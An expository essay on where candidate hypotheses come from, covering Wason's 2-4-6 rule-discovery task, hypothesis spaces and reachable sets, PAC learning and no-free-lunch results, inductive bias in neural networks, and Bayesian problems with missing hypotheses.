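# Where Candidate Solutions Come From: Hypothesis Spaces, Generators and General Intelligence

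## Candidates, generators and evaluators

Candidate generation is the part of problem solving that produces options, such as the diagnoses a doctor thinks of, the moves a chess program looks at, or the explanations a scientist tests. Evaluation then checks or scores those options. Any system that solves problems has to do both, but researchers have written much more about evaluation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, reviewed thirty years of work on how people test hypotheses and remarked that the question of how people generate them had received much less attention, possibly because it is harder to answer. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, found the same imbalance more than twenty years later.

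A psychology experiment from 1960 shows both processes at work on a problem small enough to follow line by line.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down three numbers of her own and her reason for choosing them, and Wason told her whether the numbers conformed. She kept proposing sets of three until she felt highly confident that she had the rule, then announced it. If she was wrong, he told her so and she carried on. The session ended when she got the rule, gave up, or passed 45 minutes.

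The rule was "three numbers in increasing order of magnitude". Six students announced it on their first attempt. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. Later studies have had similar results. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* puts the usual first-attempt success rate at about 20%.

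In Wason's experiment, the 22 students who announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four triples on average, against eight for the students who were right first time. Fifteen of the 22 had written no triples that clashed with the reasons they had given. For 18 of them, the reason given for the first triple reappeared as at least part of the rule they announced. So most of them seem to have settled on an idea almost at once and then collected cases that fitted it.

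Testing only triples that fit a hypothesis can't refute it in Wason's task, as Klayman and Ha explained. Suppose a student thinks the numbers go up in twos. She tries 8, 10, 12 and hears "yes". She will hear "yes" to every triple that fits her hypothesis, because the true rule is simply that the numbers go up. Only a triple that breaks her rule, such as 2, 4, 7, can refute it. Klayman and Ha called her habit the positive test strategy. They objected to the label "confirmation bias" because the strategy is often a good one, although it fails in Wason's task. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", her hypothesis would have been too broad instead of too narrow. Then 1, 3, 5, which fits her hypothesis, would have drawn a "no", and triples outside her hypothesis would have taught her nothing.

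That account covers only testing, but the students also had to think of rules to test. Wason noted that a person can refute a rule without having another to put in its place. Suppose a student has thought of only three rules: consecutive even numbers, numbers going up in twos, and evenly spaced ascending numbers. She tries 1, 4, 9 and hears "yes", which refutes all three and leaves her with no rule to announce. No further triple can confirm "increasing order" for her until she thinks of that rule, even though every "yes" on her record sheet already supports it. Klayman and Ha likewise call falsification "only a first step", because the investigator still has to build a new hypothesis.

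Wason printed the full records of six students, two of whom began with wrong rules and found the right one after 17 and 38 minutes. In both records, the first ascending triple with uneven gaps (1, 4, 9 in one and 1, 3, 13 in the other) already has the correct rule written beside it as the reason for trying it, so both students thought of the rule before the test that could have prompted it. Two records prove very little, but a surprising result does not seem to have led either student to the correct rule.

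In a third record, a 19-year-old first-year student announced that the numbers rise by two, then that the middle number is the mean of the outer two, then that the gap between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. The last two are the same rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes without naming the correct rule, and every ascending triple she had written was evenly spaced. She may have failed to test her rule, or nothing else worth testing may have occurred to her. The record is consistent with both explanations.

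A *candidate* is an option that a system puts forward for testing. In Wason's 2-4-6 task the candidates are rules, but in other settings they may be plans, programs, proof steps or actions. The *generator* is the process that produces candidates, and the *evaluator* is the process that scores or checks them. In Wason's task, generation happens entirely in the student's head, while evaluation is shared between the experimenter and the student, who chooses the triples and interprets the replies.

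Recent experiments with language models suggest that a model can get better at generating guesses without getting better at testing them. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the task on eleven model set-ups, with 45 turns per game and a variety of hidden number rules. Some of the models could run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. For the smallest, Qwen3-8B, thinking raised the success rate from 6% to 21% but made its testing more one-sided. The number of triples it tried that disagreed with its current guess, for each one that agreed, fell from 0.35 to 0.15. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that thinking models may reach harder rules that the others fail to guess, which would be an improvement in the generator.

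Testing matters too. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words, so that a model might see three vertebrates and have to find the rule "animal". Across 12 models, those that mostly tried examples fitting their own hypothesis did much worse (a rank correlation of −0.78 with success). The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, so the contrast between the two findings matters more here than the success rates.

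### Three nested sets

A system can miss a right answer because it cannot express it or because it never produces it. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, compares a learner to an English typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter can produce *The Tempest*, even if nobody ever types it, but not a poem in Russian. In Perfors's terms, the latent hypothesis space is everything the typewriter could type, and the explicit hypothesis space is the pages typed so far. The plainer terms are *hypothesis space*, for every candidate that a system's language or architecture can express, and *considered set*, for the candidates that the system produces and tests on a given occasion.

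The *reachable set* is the part of the hypothesis space that a system's search would produce within a given amount of time and computation. It contains the considered set. The reachable set can be much smaller than the hypothesis space. For example, a typewriter can express *The Tempest*, but a typist who hits keys at random will not produce it in any realistic length of time. Perfors raises the same issue by asking whether a learner can find a hypothesis efficiently, which depends on where the search starts and how it moves.

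For a generator that works partly by chance, the edge of the reachable set is a matter of degree. Say the generator produces a particular candidate with probability $q$ at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the candidate turns up at least once in $n$ attempts is then

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$, ten attempts give a chance of about 10% and three hundred give about 95%. The full set of $q$ values, one for each candidate, is the *proposal distribution*. A larger budget raises the chance for every candidate with $q$ above zero, but it doesn't help a candidate with $q = 0$, even if the system could express it.

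The distinction matters when something goes wrong, because a cure for one kind of failure does little for another. Suppose a program describes every rule by a starting number and a constant step, so that all its hypotheses have the form $a, a+d, a+2d$. It can express "going up in twos" but not "increasing". It needs a richer language, and more time, more triples or cleverer tests will not make up for the lack of one. As far as anyone can tell, none of Wason's students had this problem. They were adults who knew what "increasing" means, and by Jhaveri and colleagues' count of his results, 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

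A student may instead have the words for the rule but be searching in a way that would not lead her to it in 45 minutes, as may be true of the 19-year-old who gave up. She needs more time or a different way of coming up with ideas, and a small change to the instructions seems to provide a different way. In the dual-goal version of the task, the experimenter asks for two complementary rules, called Dax (the original ascending rule) and Med (everything else). Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, report success rates of about 20% for the standard task and over 60% for this one. The two versions have the same logical structure, and the new wording cannot have added to what students can express. Ball and Gale found that the gain depended on whether the student produced at least one descending triple. Their explanation is that a descending triple helps people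 see which contrast separates the two rules; with 6, 4, 2 on the sheet, order is an obvious thing to think about.

The gain may not come entirely from the generator, because the instruction improves the student's tests as well as her ideas. When she looks for examples of Med, she is in effect also testing Dax with cases that should fall outside it.

People also fail to consider candidates that are well within their reach. Thirteen of Wason's students announced exactly one wrong rule. Three of them announced nothing further, but the other ten gave the correct rule at their next attempt, so it cannot have been hard for them to find. Wason thought that repeated confirmations had stopped them from considering that there might be an alternative, and that announcing a wrong rule removed this block. These students needed a reason to keep looking, not a new vocabulary or, it seems, a new way of thinking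 up rules.

All of these differ from a fault in the evaluator, where the system has the right candidate but rejects it, or accepts a wrong one because three triples fit it. Better tests fix that kind of fault. But all these failures, including the evaluator's, can look the same from outside. An observer who sees only a wrong answer, or no answer, cannot tell which set lacked the right candidate, or whether any did.

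### What "learning" can mean

The word "learning" covers at least three things that bear differently on the generator, and arguments about intelligence slide between them rather easily.

In its narrowest use, learning is *choosing within a fixed space*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and uses data to decide among them. Bayesian models make this exact. Each hypothesis $h$ has a prior probability $P(h)$, the weight it carries before the data $d$ are seen, and the data change that weight according to

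$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Navarro and Perfors describe an ideal player of Wason's game who holds every plausible rule in mind, eliminates those inconsistent with each reply, and spreads belief evenly over the rest. Her best next question is one whose answer would be "yes" under exactly half of the remaining rules. Real players, they point out, can keep only a few rules in working memory, perhaps just one, so this ideal assumes away what most of Wason's students found hard.

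A much wider use counts *any lasting change that experience makes* in a system, including a change to its generator. Jhaveri and colleagues, for example, gave six thinking models two instructions that psychologists had devised for people, the dual-goal version and advice to think in opposites. With these in the prompt, the models' average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. But a prompt doesn't change the model itself, and the improvement disappears when the instructions are removed. So they also fine-tuned models (trained them further) on examples of the behaviour that the instructions had produced. The fine-tuned models were less likely to test only what fitted their guess, and this carried over to a different puzzle, the Blicket test, in which the player has to work out which objects set off a machine. Experience had changed how the models explored, which goes beyond finding the right rule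 in one game.

Learning can also mean *becoming better at learning new tasks*. In a tutorial, Perfors and colleagues (2011) distinguish between generalising from examples, as a child does when working out which things the word "dog" applies to, and learning the constraints that make the next category easier to learn. They treat constructing or selecting a suitable hypothesis space as a further problem. A student in Wason's experiment who became better at a different rule-finding puzzle would have learned in this sense, even if she never found the rule about ascending numbers.

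One disputed question that depends on these distinctions is whether generating candidates is a separate capacity, so that a person or machine could be good at it but poor at evaluation, or the reverse. Schulz (2018), in *The troubled mind*, a talk to cognitive scientists, quotes the view that finding the right hypotheses is often much harder than deciding between them. That could be true even if there is no separate capacity, because good candidates might come from earlier learning plus enough search.

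The other question is whether describing general intelligence as the ability to learn misleads people about what intelligence requires. If learning means choosing within a fixed space, the description excludes the generator by definition. Perfors, however, uses "learning" for the entire process of generating and testing hypotheses, which includes the generator. A critic would then have to show that talk of learning draws attention away from the generator in practice. That claim is about how people think and what they choose to measure, and it is harder to establish.

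## How learning theory treats the hypothesis space

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs. It mostly treats learning in the narrow sense of choosing a hypothesis from a fixed space, and can quantify how the size of that space affects the choice. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) gave the subject much of its present form when he asked which classes of concepts a machine could learn in a reasonable number of steps.

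### A guarantee for a fixed set of rules

Suppose a panel has ten switches and a lamp. Each switch is up or down, so there are 1,024 settings, and an unknown rule determines which ones light the lamp. The learner sees $m$ random settings and whether each one lights the lamp, then predicts whether new settings from the same source will light it. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, the model that grew out of Valiant's paper, the learner should find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new settings. It only has to succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The guarantee must hold however common or rare each setting is.

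The hypothesis class $H$, learning theory's name for the hypothesis space, is the set of rules the learner may choose from. If $H$ contains no good rule, more data will not help. Someone has to supply $H$ before the learner sees any examples. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, pointed out that the PAC model takes $H$ as given and includes no account of where it comes from.

Suppose that $H$ is finite and that one of its rules is perfect. The learner picks any rule in $H$ that fits all $m$ examples. Now take a bad rule, one that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of settings. It fits a single random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon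 m}$. This chance is no greater than $\delta$ as long as

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Suppose $H$ contains only conjunctions, rules such as "the lamp is on when switch 1 is up and switch 4 is down". A conjunction can require a switch to be up, require it to be down, or ignore it, so $n$ switches give $3^n$ conjunctions, as Vempala (2023) explains in *PAC Learning*. Ten switches give 59,049. For the learner to be 95% sure ($\delta = 0.05$) of a rule that is at least 90% accurate ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), $10 \times (10.99 + 3.00)$, or about 140 examples, are enough. The learner can easily find a rule that fits them without checking all 59,049 one at a time. It starts with all twenty possible conditions and crosses out each one that fails in an example where the lamp is on.

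If $H$ instead contains every possible rule, it has $2^{1024}$ members, one for each way of assigning "on" or "off" to the 1,024 settings. The bound rises to about 7,130 examples, nearly seven times the number of settings. It is still correct but useless, because a learner that copied each example into a table would need fewer. If all settings are equally likely, about 2,360 random draws leave only a tenth of them unseen. A learner using this $H$ also can't do better than a table, because for any setting it has not seen, exactly half of the rules that fit its data turn the lamp on and half leave it off.

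Counting rules doesn't work when $H$ is infinite. If the panel had a dial, "the lamp is on above some reading" would be a different rule for each reading. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, replaces the count. It is the size $d$ of the largest set of inputs that the rules in $H$ can label in all $2^d$ ways. Threshold rules can label one dial reading either way, but none can label a low reading "on" and a higher one "off", so their VC dimension is 1. The gap between a rule's error on the sample and its true error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/m}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Baxter stresses that the error can still be large when the gap is small. If $H$ is badly chosen, even its best rule will have a high error, which the learner can estimate reliably.

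### Three sources of error

Suppose the panel works like a staircase light, so that the lamp is on when exactly one of switches 1 and 2 is up. No conjunction expresses this rule. The best available, "switch 1 up and switch 2 down", misses one of the two ways of lighting the lamp, and is wrong a quarter of the time if all settings are equally likely. The learner's goal is now only to get close to the best rule in $H$, and this takes more examples, because the number needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. It takes about 700 examples to be 95% sure that no conjunction's true error exceeds its sample error by more than 0.1.

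Learning theorists separate this kind of shortfall from two others. Write $R$ for the true error of a rule, $R^*$ for the lowest error that any rule at all could have, $h_H$ for the best rule in $H$, $h_S$ for the rule in $H$ that best fits the sample, and $\hat h$ for the rule that the learner actually returns. Then

$$R(\hat h) - R^* = \underbrace{R(h_H) - R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(h_S) - R(h_H)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h_S)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

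Approximation error comes from restricting the learner to $H$, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains. Estimation error comes from judging rules by a sample, and optimisation error comes from stopping at a rule that fits the sample less well than the best one in $H$. For the staircase light and conjunctions, the approximation error is fixed at 0.25.

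Optimisation error is the closest concept in learning theory to the difference between a hypothesis space and a reachable set. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) defines it as the gap, on the training sample, between the error a learner achieves within its computational resources and the smallest error achievable in the space. According to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), a learner with limited time may have to use fewer examples or a simpler $H$ in order to search more thoroughly. Using fewer examples can raise estimation error, and using a simpler $H$ can raise approximation error.

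The match is imperfect, though, as Wason's 2-4-6 task shows. A student who believes that the numbers go up in twos, and who has tried only triples that do, has a rule that fits all her data. Her optimisation error is therefore zero, even if she has never thought of the correct rule, "increasing order". Her mistake falls under estimation error, because her sample did not separate the two rules. (She also chose the sample herself, whereas PAC guarantees assume random examples.) A missing candidate therefore adds to optimisation error only when it would have fitted the data better than the learner's current rule. When the two fit equally well, the formula does not distinguish a learner who considered the right rule and passed it over from one who never thought of it.

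### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that a learner cannot do without $H$ and rely on the data alone. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a problem that has three yes/no features and so eight possible cases. Suppose each case has one of two labels and the learner has seen the labels of six cases. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, one of the four ways makes both predictions right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong. If all four are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half on the two unseen cases.

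The general form of the theorem, due to Wolpert and Schaffer in the 1990s, covers any yes/no classification problem with a finite number of inputs. It considers every learner, meaning any fixed procedure that turns data into a rule. Averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs, with equal weight on each, a learner's expected error on inputs outside its training set is exactly 1/2. A second version doesn't average over labellings. For every learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although some other learner makes no errors on that task. Hirata (2025) published a formal proof of this version in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

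These results don't show that all learning algorithms are equally good, though people have read them that way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming a world in which the past carries no information about the future, so it is hardly surprising that no learning method beats another there. Wolpert accepted that algorithms differ in practice, but claimed that anyone who prefers one has to justify the belief that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert also has to justify the equal weights and the assumption that the world's problems come from a fixed distribution at all.

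The two sides nevertheless agree on what matters for the source of $H$, which is that data alone cannot supply it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is a set of hypotheses that somebody has chosen. Relative to that choice, theory can show that picking the rule with the fewest errors on the sample is better than picking the one with the most. It can't justify the choice itself, and they concede that the justification may go back without end, since each assumption rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. The theorems are also silent on whether a good rule would ever occur to the learner. (Wolpert and Macready proved companion results for search.)

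### A prior in place of a count

A learner need not treat all the rules in $H$ alike. The proof for finite classes gives every rule the same share of the permitted risk $\delta$, but the shares can be unequal. Give each rule $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and fix them before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $H$ satisfies

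$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}},$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is its error on the sample. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes much of this bound because the size of $H$ has dropped out of it. With equal weights, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is just $\ln|H|$ again.

For the ten-switch panel, let $H$ contain all $2^{1024}$ rules, but divide half of the prior weight equally among the 59,049 conjunctions and the other half equally among the remaining rules. For a rule that fits the sample perfectly, $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|H|$ in the earlier formula. If a conjunction fits, about 147 examples are enough, compared with 140 when $H$ contained only conjunctions. With those seven extra examples, the learner can keep every other rule available. If the rule that fits is not a conjunction, the learner still needs about 7,135 examples.

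The bound can also be stated in terms of description length. If a rule takes $b$ bits to write down in some code fixed in advance, the learner can give it a weight of $2^{-b}$, and each extra bit then requires about seven more examples at this level of accuracy. (The seven extra examples above are for one bit, which records whether the rule is a conjunction.) The most general version, Solomonoff's prior, weights rules by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Wilson describes how to apply the bound to a neural network by training it, measuring its error on the training data, compressing it, and putting the file size into the bound. Researchers have obtained informative guarantees this way for models with billions of parameters.

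Someone still has to choose the code, and which hypotheses count as short depends on that choice. *Limitations*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, gives an example with three yes/no variables. The statement "an odd number of the three are true" is complicated when written in those variables, but it is a single symbol in a second vocabulary that describes the same eight cases using different combinations of the variables. One of the original variables is just as complicated in the second vocabulary, so neither the statement nor that variable is simpler in itself.

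The prior $P(h)$ is the weight that a rule $h$ carries in the guarantee, not the probability that the learner will propose $h$ as a candidate. The guarantee applies to whatever rule the learner returns, regardless of how the learner found it. A short rule with a high prior may still be very hard to find.

### Learning the space from related tasks

Baxter's paper is an attempt to say where $H$ could come from. He thought that choosing it was often the hardest part of a machine learning problem, and that experts usually did it by hand. In his model, the learner faces a stream of related tasks, such as telling A from all other characters, then B from all others, and so on. It receives a family of hypothesis spaces and has to choose one that will suit tasks it has not yet met. Formally, tasks $T$ come from a distribution $Q$, and the learner looks for the space $H$ with the smallest value of

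$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H) = \mathbb{E}_{T \sim Q}\left[\min_{h \in H} R_T(h)\right],$$

which is the average error of the best rule that $H$ contains for each task. Since the learner doesn't know $Q$, it uses a sample of $n$ tasks with $m$ examples of each. Baxter proved that if both numbers are large enough, a space that does well on the sampled tasks will probably do well on new tasks from the same source.

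Suppose a building has many panels, each with ten switches and a lamp. Each lamp depends on a conjunction of switch settings, which may include the extra condition that two particular switches differ. This pair is the same on every panel, but the learner doesn't know which it is. There are 45 possible pairs, so the family has 45 hypothesis spaces, each containing at most $3^{11}$ rules. A learner that sees only one panel has to allow for all 45 spaces, and by the finite-class bound about 189 examples are enough to learn the panel's rule. Once the learner has identified the pair from earlier panels, 151 examples are enough for the next one.

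The savings can be much larger for neural networks. Baxter considered networks that use $W$ adjustable weights to compute $k$ features from the input, then combine the features in a simple way for each task. With $n$ tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows roughly as $k + W/n$. For 10 features and 10,000 weights, that quantity falls from 10,010 with one task to 20 with a thousand. The formula omits constants, and the number of tasks needed to be confident about new ones also grows with $W$. But the idea worked in at least one experiment Baxter describes, where a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for learning 2,600 others.

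The family of spaces, however, is itself given, just as $H$ was. If no space in it suits the tasks, the learner can't succeed. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's *hyper-bias* and argues that making this choice is often far easier than choosing a single space. An engineer who doesn't know which features matter can still guess that some useful set exists, and supply a large network that might find it.

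That is a good practical answer, and the later success of large networks supports it. But it does not stop the regress, because someone still has to supply the family of spaces. Baxter's learner also never gains a rule it could not express at the start. In the example of the building with many panels, it begins with 45 spaces and ends with one, so it has learned which rules it can ignore.

### Networks that can express almost anything

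Choosing a modern neural network excludes very little from $H$, because a large enough network can approximate almost any function of its inputs. On the classical view this should be a disadvantage, since a larger $H$ lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, remarks that for some architectures in practical use this trade-off suggests, but does not prove, that learning should be impossible. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that the trade-off is not a universal law and does not follow from the decomposition of error.

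Wilson's explanation is that a learner can have a *soft inductive bias*, a preference among rules that excludes none of them. He compares three polynomial models fitted to data. The first is second-order and can only make simple curves, while the second is fifteenth-order and can make very wiggly ones. The third is also fifteenth-order, but it has a penalty that rises steeply with the order of each term, so it uses the higher-order terms only when they are needed to fit the data. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, the third model did at least as well as the other two. Wilson concludes that restricting the hypothesis space is unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The panel with its seven extra examples supports him on how much data a learner needs, but it doesn't show how long a search through the larger space would take.

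A soft preference helps only if it suits the world, as Wolpert stressed. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the preference of neural networks does. The no-free-lunch theorem averages uniformly over datasets, almost all of which are patternless. At most one bit string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well. To look for a matching preference in the networks, they rearranged tables of data on topics such as airline delays as images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The description-length bound still guaranteed much of the accuracy that these networks achieved, although the "images" had no spatial structure. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave far higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that untrained language models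 with random weights had the same preference.

The result with random weights is the most telling of these, because training cannot have produced that preference, so it must come from the architecture. The evidence that the world is orderly is weaker. People collect datasets because they expect to find patterns in them, so we would expect datasets to be compressible even if the world in general is less orderly. Wilson also co-authored the paper by Goldblum and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

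The training procedure adds its own bias. Baxter mentions in a footnote that a learner's bias depends on how it uses its hypothesis space as well as on what the space contains, and gives the example of stopping a network's training early. Training starts from particular weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some functions much sooner than others that fit the data equally well. This makes the inductive bias hard to distinguish from the reachable set, since a network may "prefer" a function only in the sense that training reaches it first. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) separates what a model can represent from the weight it gives to each possibility, and warns that a space containing the truth is not enough for efficient learning. For a large network, then, knowing that $H$ contains the right function is of little use, because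 $H$ contains almost every function.

### Whether learned features make a new space

One objection is that this account underrates what networks learn. A network that starts from raw pixels may develop internal features that respond to edges, wheels or faces, and it can then express "a face next to a wheel" in one simple step. Wilson himself lists this *representation learning* among the things that do set deep learning apart. The network seems to create a new hypothesis space for itself.

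In Baxter's model, each setting of the feature weights $w$ defines a space $H_w$ of all the rules the final layer can build from those features. When training changes $w$, the final layer gets a different space, including rules it could not build before. For example, no conjunction of switch positions expresses the staircase light rule, but a single condition is enough once there is a feature for "switches 1 and 2 differ". The objection is therefore correct if the learner is the final layer.

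The objection fails if the learner is the whole network. The network could already express every rule in every $H_w$, because an engineer fixed the range of possible weights when building it. Training selected one $w$ from that range. Freezing the features for later tasks reduces the set of rules the network can express, since a final layer that has only the feature for switches 1 and 2 can't express the rule for a staircase light controlled by switches 3 and 4.

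But the second answer is trivial if $H$ contains nearly every function of the inputs, because anything a network learned about those inputs would then count as selected from what was already there, not as new. The objection still has force if it is about the reachable set. A feature learned over a thousand tasks can let a network learn a rule from a few dozen examples, when the same network might never have found that rule starting from raw inputs.

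## When the right hypothesis is missing

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses a learner has. If the right one is missing, the probabilities of the wrong ones still add up to 1, and one of them can end up looking almost certain.

### A restaurant inspection

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for *Salmonella* with a test strip. She has two hypotheses. If the kitchen is careful, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it is careless, the chance is 20%. All five strips come out positive. The probability of this is $0.01^5 = 10^{-10}$ for a careful kitchen and $0.2^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ for a careless one. If she starts with equal priors, then

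$$P(\text{careless} \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times 3.2 \times 10^{-4}}{0.5 \times 3.2 \times 10^{-4} + 0.5 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 0.9999997.$$

The denominator should be $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence. Adding the contributions of the two hypotheses gives $P(E)$ only if the hypotheses are *exhaustive*, meaning one of them must be true. The inspector has reason to doubt this, because even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about once in 3,000 visits. Perhaps the strips are contaminated and turn positive whatever she tests.

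One way to allow for this is to add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "none of the above". Suppose she gives it a prior of 1% and splits the other 99% equally between the two kitchens. She also needs a number $x$ for the probability of five positives if the catch-all is true. The denominator gains a term $0.01x$, and her conclusion now depends on $x$:

| $x$ | Careless kitchen | None of the above |
|---|---|---|
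| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1/32 | 34% | 66% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The middle row shows what she would get if, under the catch-all, each strip were as likely to be positive as negative. But she has no good way to choose between the rows. "None of the above" covers contaminated strips, mixed-up samples, a bad delivery of eggs to a careful kitchen, and explanations she has never thought of. The right $x$ is an average over all of these, weighted by plausibility, and she can't assign weights to the ones she hasn't thought of.

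The catch-all can't be dropped here, even though its prior is so small. Both named hypotheses make the evidence very improbable, so the catch-all becomes more probable than the careless kitchen once $x$ exceeds about 1.6%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses the habit of ignoring implausible alternatives.

The inspector can still compare the two kitchens. The unknown term appears in both denominators and cancels, so "careless" remains 3.2 million times as probable as "careful" whatever $x$ is. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's prior and its $x$ unspecified. They accept that the inspector can then say what to believe only on the supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering.

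### Hypotheses that arrive late

Suppose the inspector now thinks the strips may be contaminated. Her original model gives that hypothesis no prior, which in practice means a prior of zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Conditioning only moves probability among the hypotheses a learner already has, so it cannot give any to a new one, a difficulty known as the *problem of new theories*.

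A learner can state a hypothesis and still be unable to confirm it if she gives it a prior probability of zero. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, considers someone who thinks that the proportion of black ravens could be anything from 0 to 1 and spreads her belief evenly over that range. "All ravens are black" is a single point in that range, so its probability is zero, and it stays at zero after she sees a thousand black ravens. She then gives only about a 50% chance that the next thousand will all be black, and about 0.1% that the next million will. If she had instead given half of her prior to "all ravens are black", the same thousand ravens would have raised its probability to 99.9%.

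The inspector also faces the *problem of old evidence*. She has already conditioned on the five positives, so conditioning on them again changes nothing, yet they are plainly the reason to suspect the strips. Scientists face the same problem. Astronomers knew about the slow drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein developed general relativity, which explained it.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a second rule for such cases. The inspector separates the new hypothesis from the catch-all, gives it a prior after the fact, and recalculates, keeping the ratios among the older hypotheses unchanged. If she gives all three named hypotheses equal priors and ignores the rest of the catch-all, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The probability of the careless kitchen falls from almost 100% to 0.03%.

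The rule is reasonable, but it leaves her a lot of freedom. An inspector who initially judged contaminated strips a million times less plausible than a careless kitchen would still blame the kitchen. She also needs to have the hypothesis before she can use the rule. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that the decision to introduce a new theory lies outside their model, although they suggest that evidence improbable under every current hypothesis may prompt it. That signal is fallible, because any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million, and nobody should look for a new theory every time they toss a coin twenty times. Improbable evidence also doesn't indicate what the new hypothesis should be.

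The same gap appears in *predictive processing*, the theory that all cognition is Bayesian inference in the brain. According to *Scientists Invent New Hypotheses, Do Brains?* (2024), the cognitive models that generate hypotheses rely on structures from outside the theory. Models that stay closer to the brain's architecture fail to explain abilities such as learning from a few examples.

### The best of a bad lot

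Philosophers have argued about missing hypotheses mostly in connection with *inference to the best explanation*, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that all the available hypotheses may be false, as *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* recounts. In that case, skill at picking the best one leads to a false conclusion. He and his co-authors set out the reasoning again in 1997, and it runs roughly as follows:

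1. People can choose only among the explanations they have actually come up with.
2. An explanation that nobody has come up with may be better than all of these.
3. So even if the best possible explanation is always true, the best available one may be false.
4. Anyone who infers that it is true therefore needs an extra premise, that no explanation outside the lot is as good as the best one in it.

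Comparing candidate explanations does not support the extra premise that one of them is true. For this reason, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, deny that inference to the best explanation is acceptable as it stands. Adding "none of these" to the candidates guarantees that they include the truth, but this catch-all explains nothing, and nobody knows how probable it makes the evidence.

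A better reply starts from what the sceptic concedes. *Is the Best Good Enough?* (Lipton, 1993) responds to forms of scepticism that grant scientists considerable inductive powers but deny them rational belief in their theories. Suppose the sceptic grants that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have. Ranking depends on background beliefs, just as the inspector's evidence favours "careless" over "careful" only if her strips are uncontaminated. People arrived at such beliefs by proposing explanations and choosing among them. If the beliefs are mostly true, as reliable ranking seems to require, then many earlier sets of candidate explanations must have contained the truth.

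This argument seriously weakens the position of anyone who completely trusts scientists' rankings but doesn't trust the lots of hypotheses they rank at all. It shows less about any particular case, because past lots may have been good while the present one is bad. The sceptic can also doubt the rankings instead of conceding that they are reliable, but this leads to a much more general scepticism.

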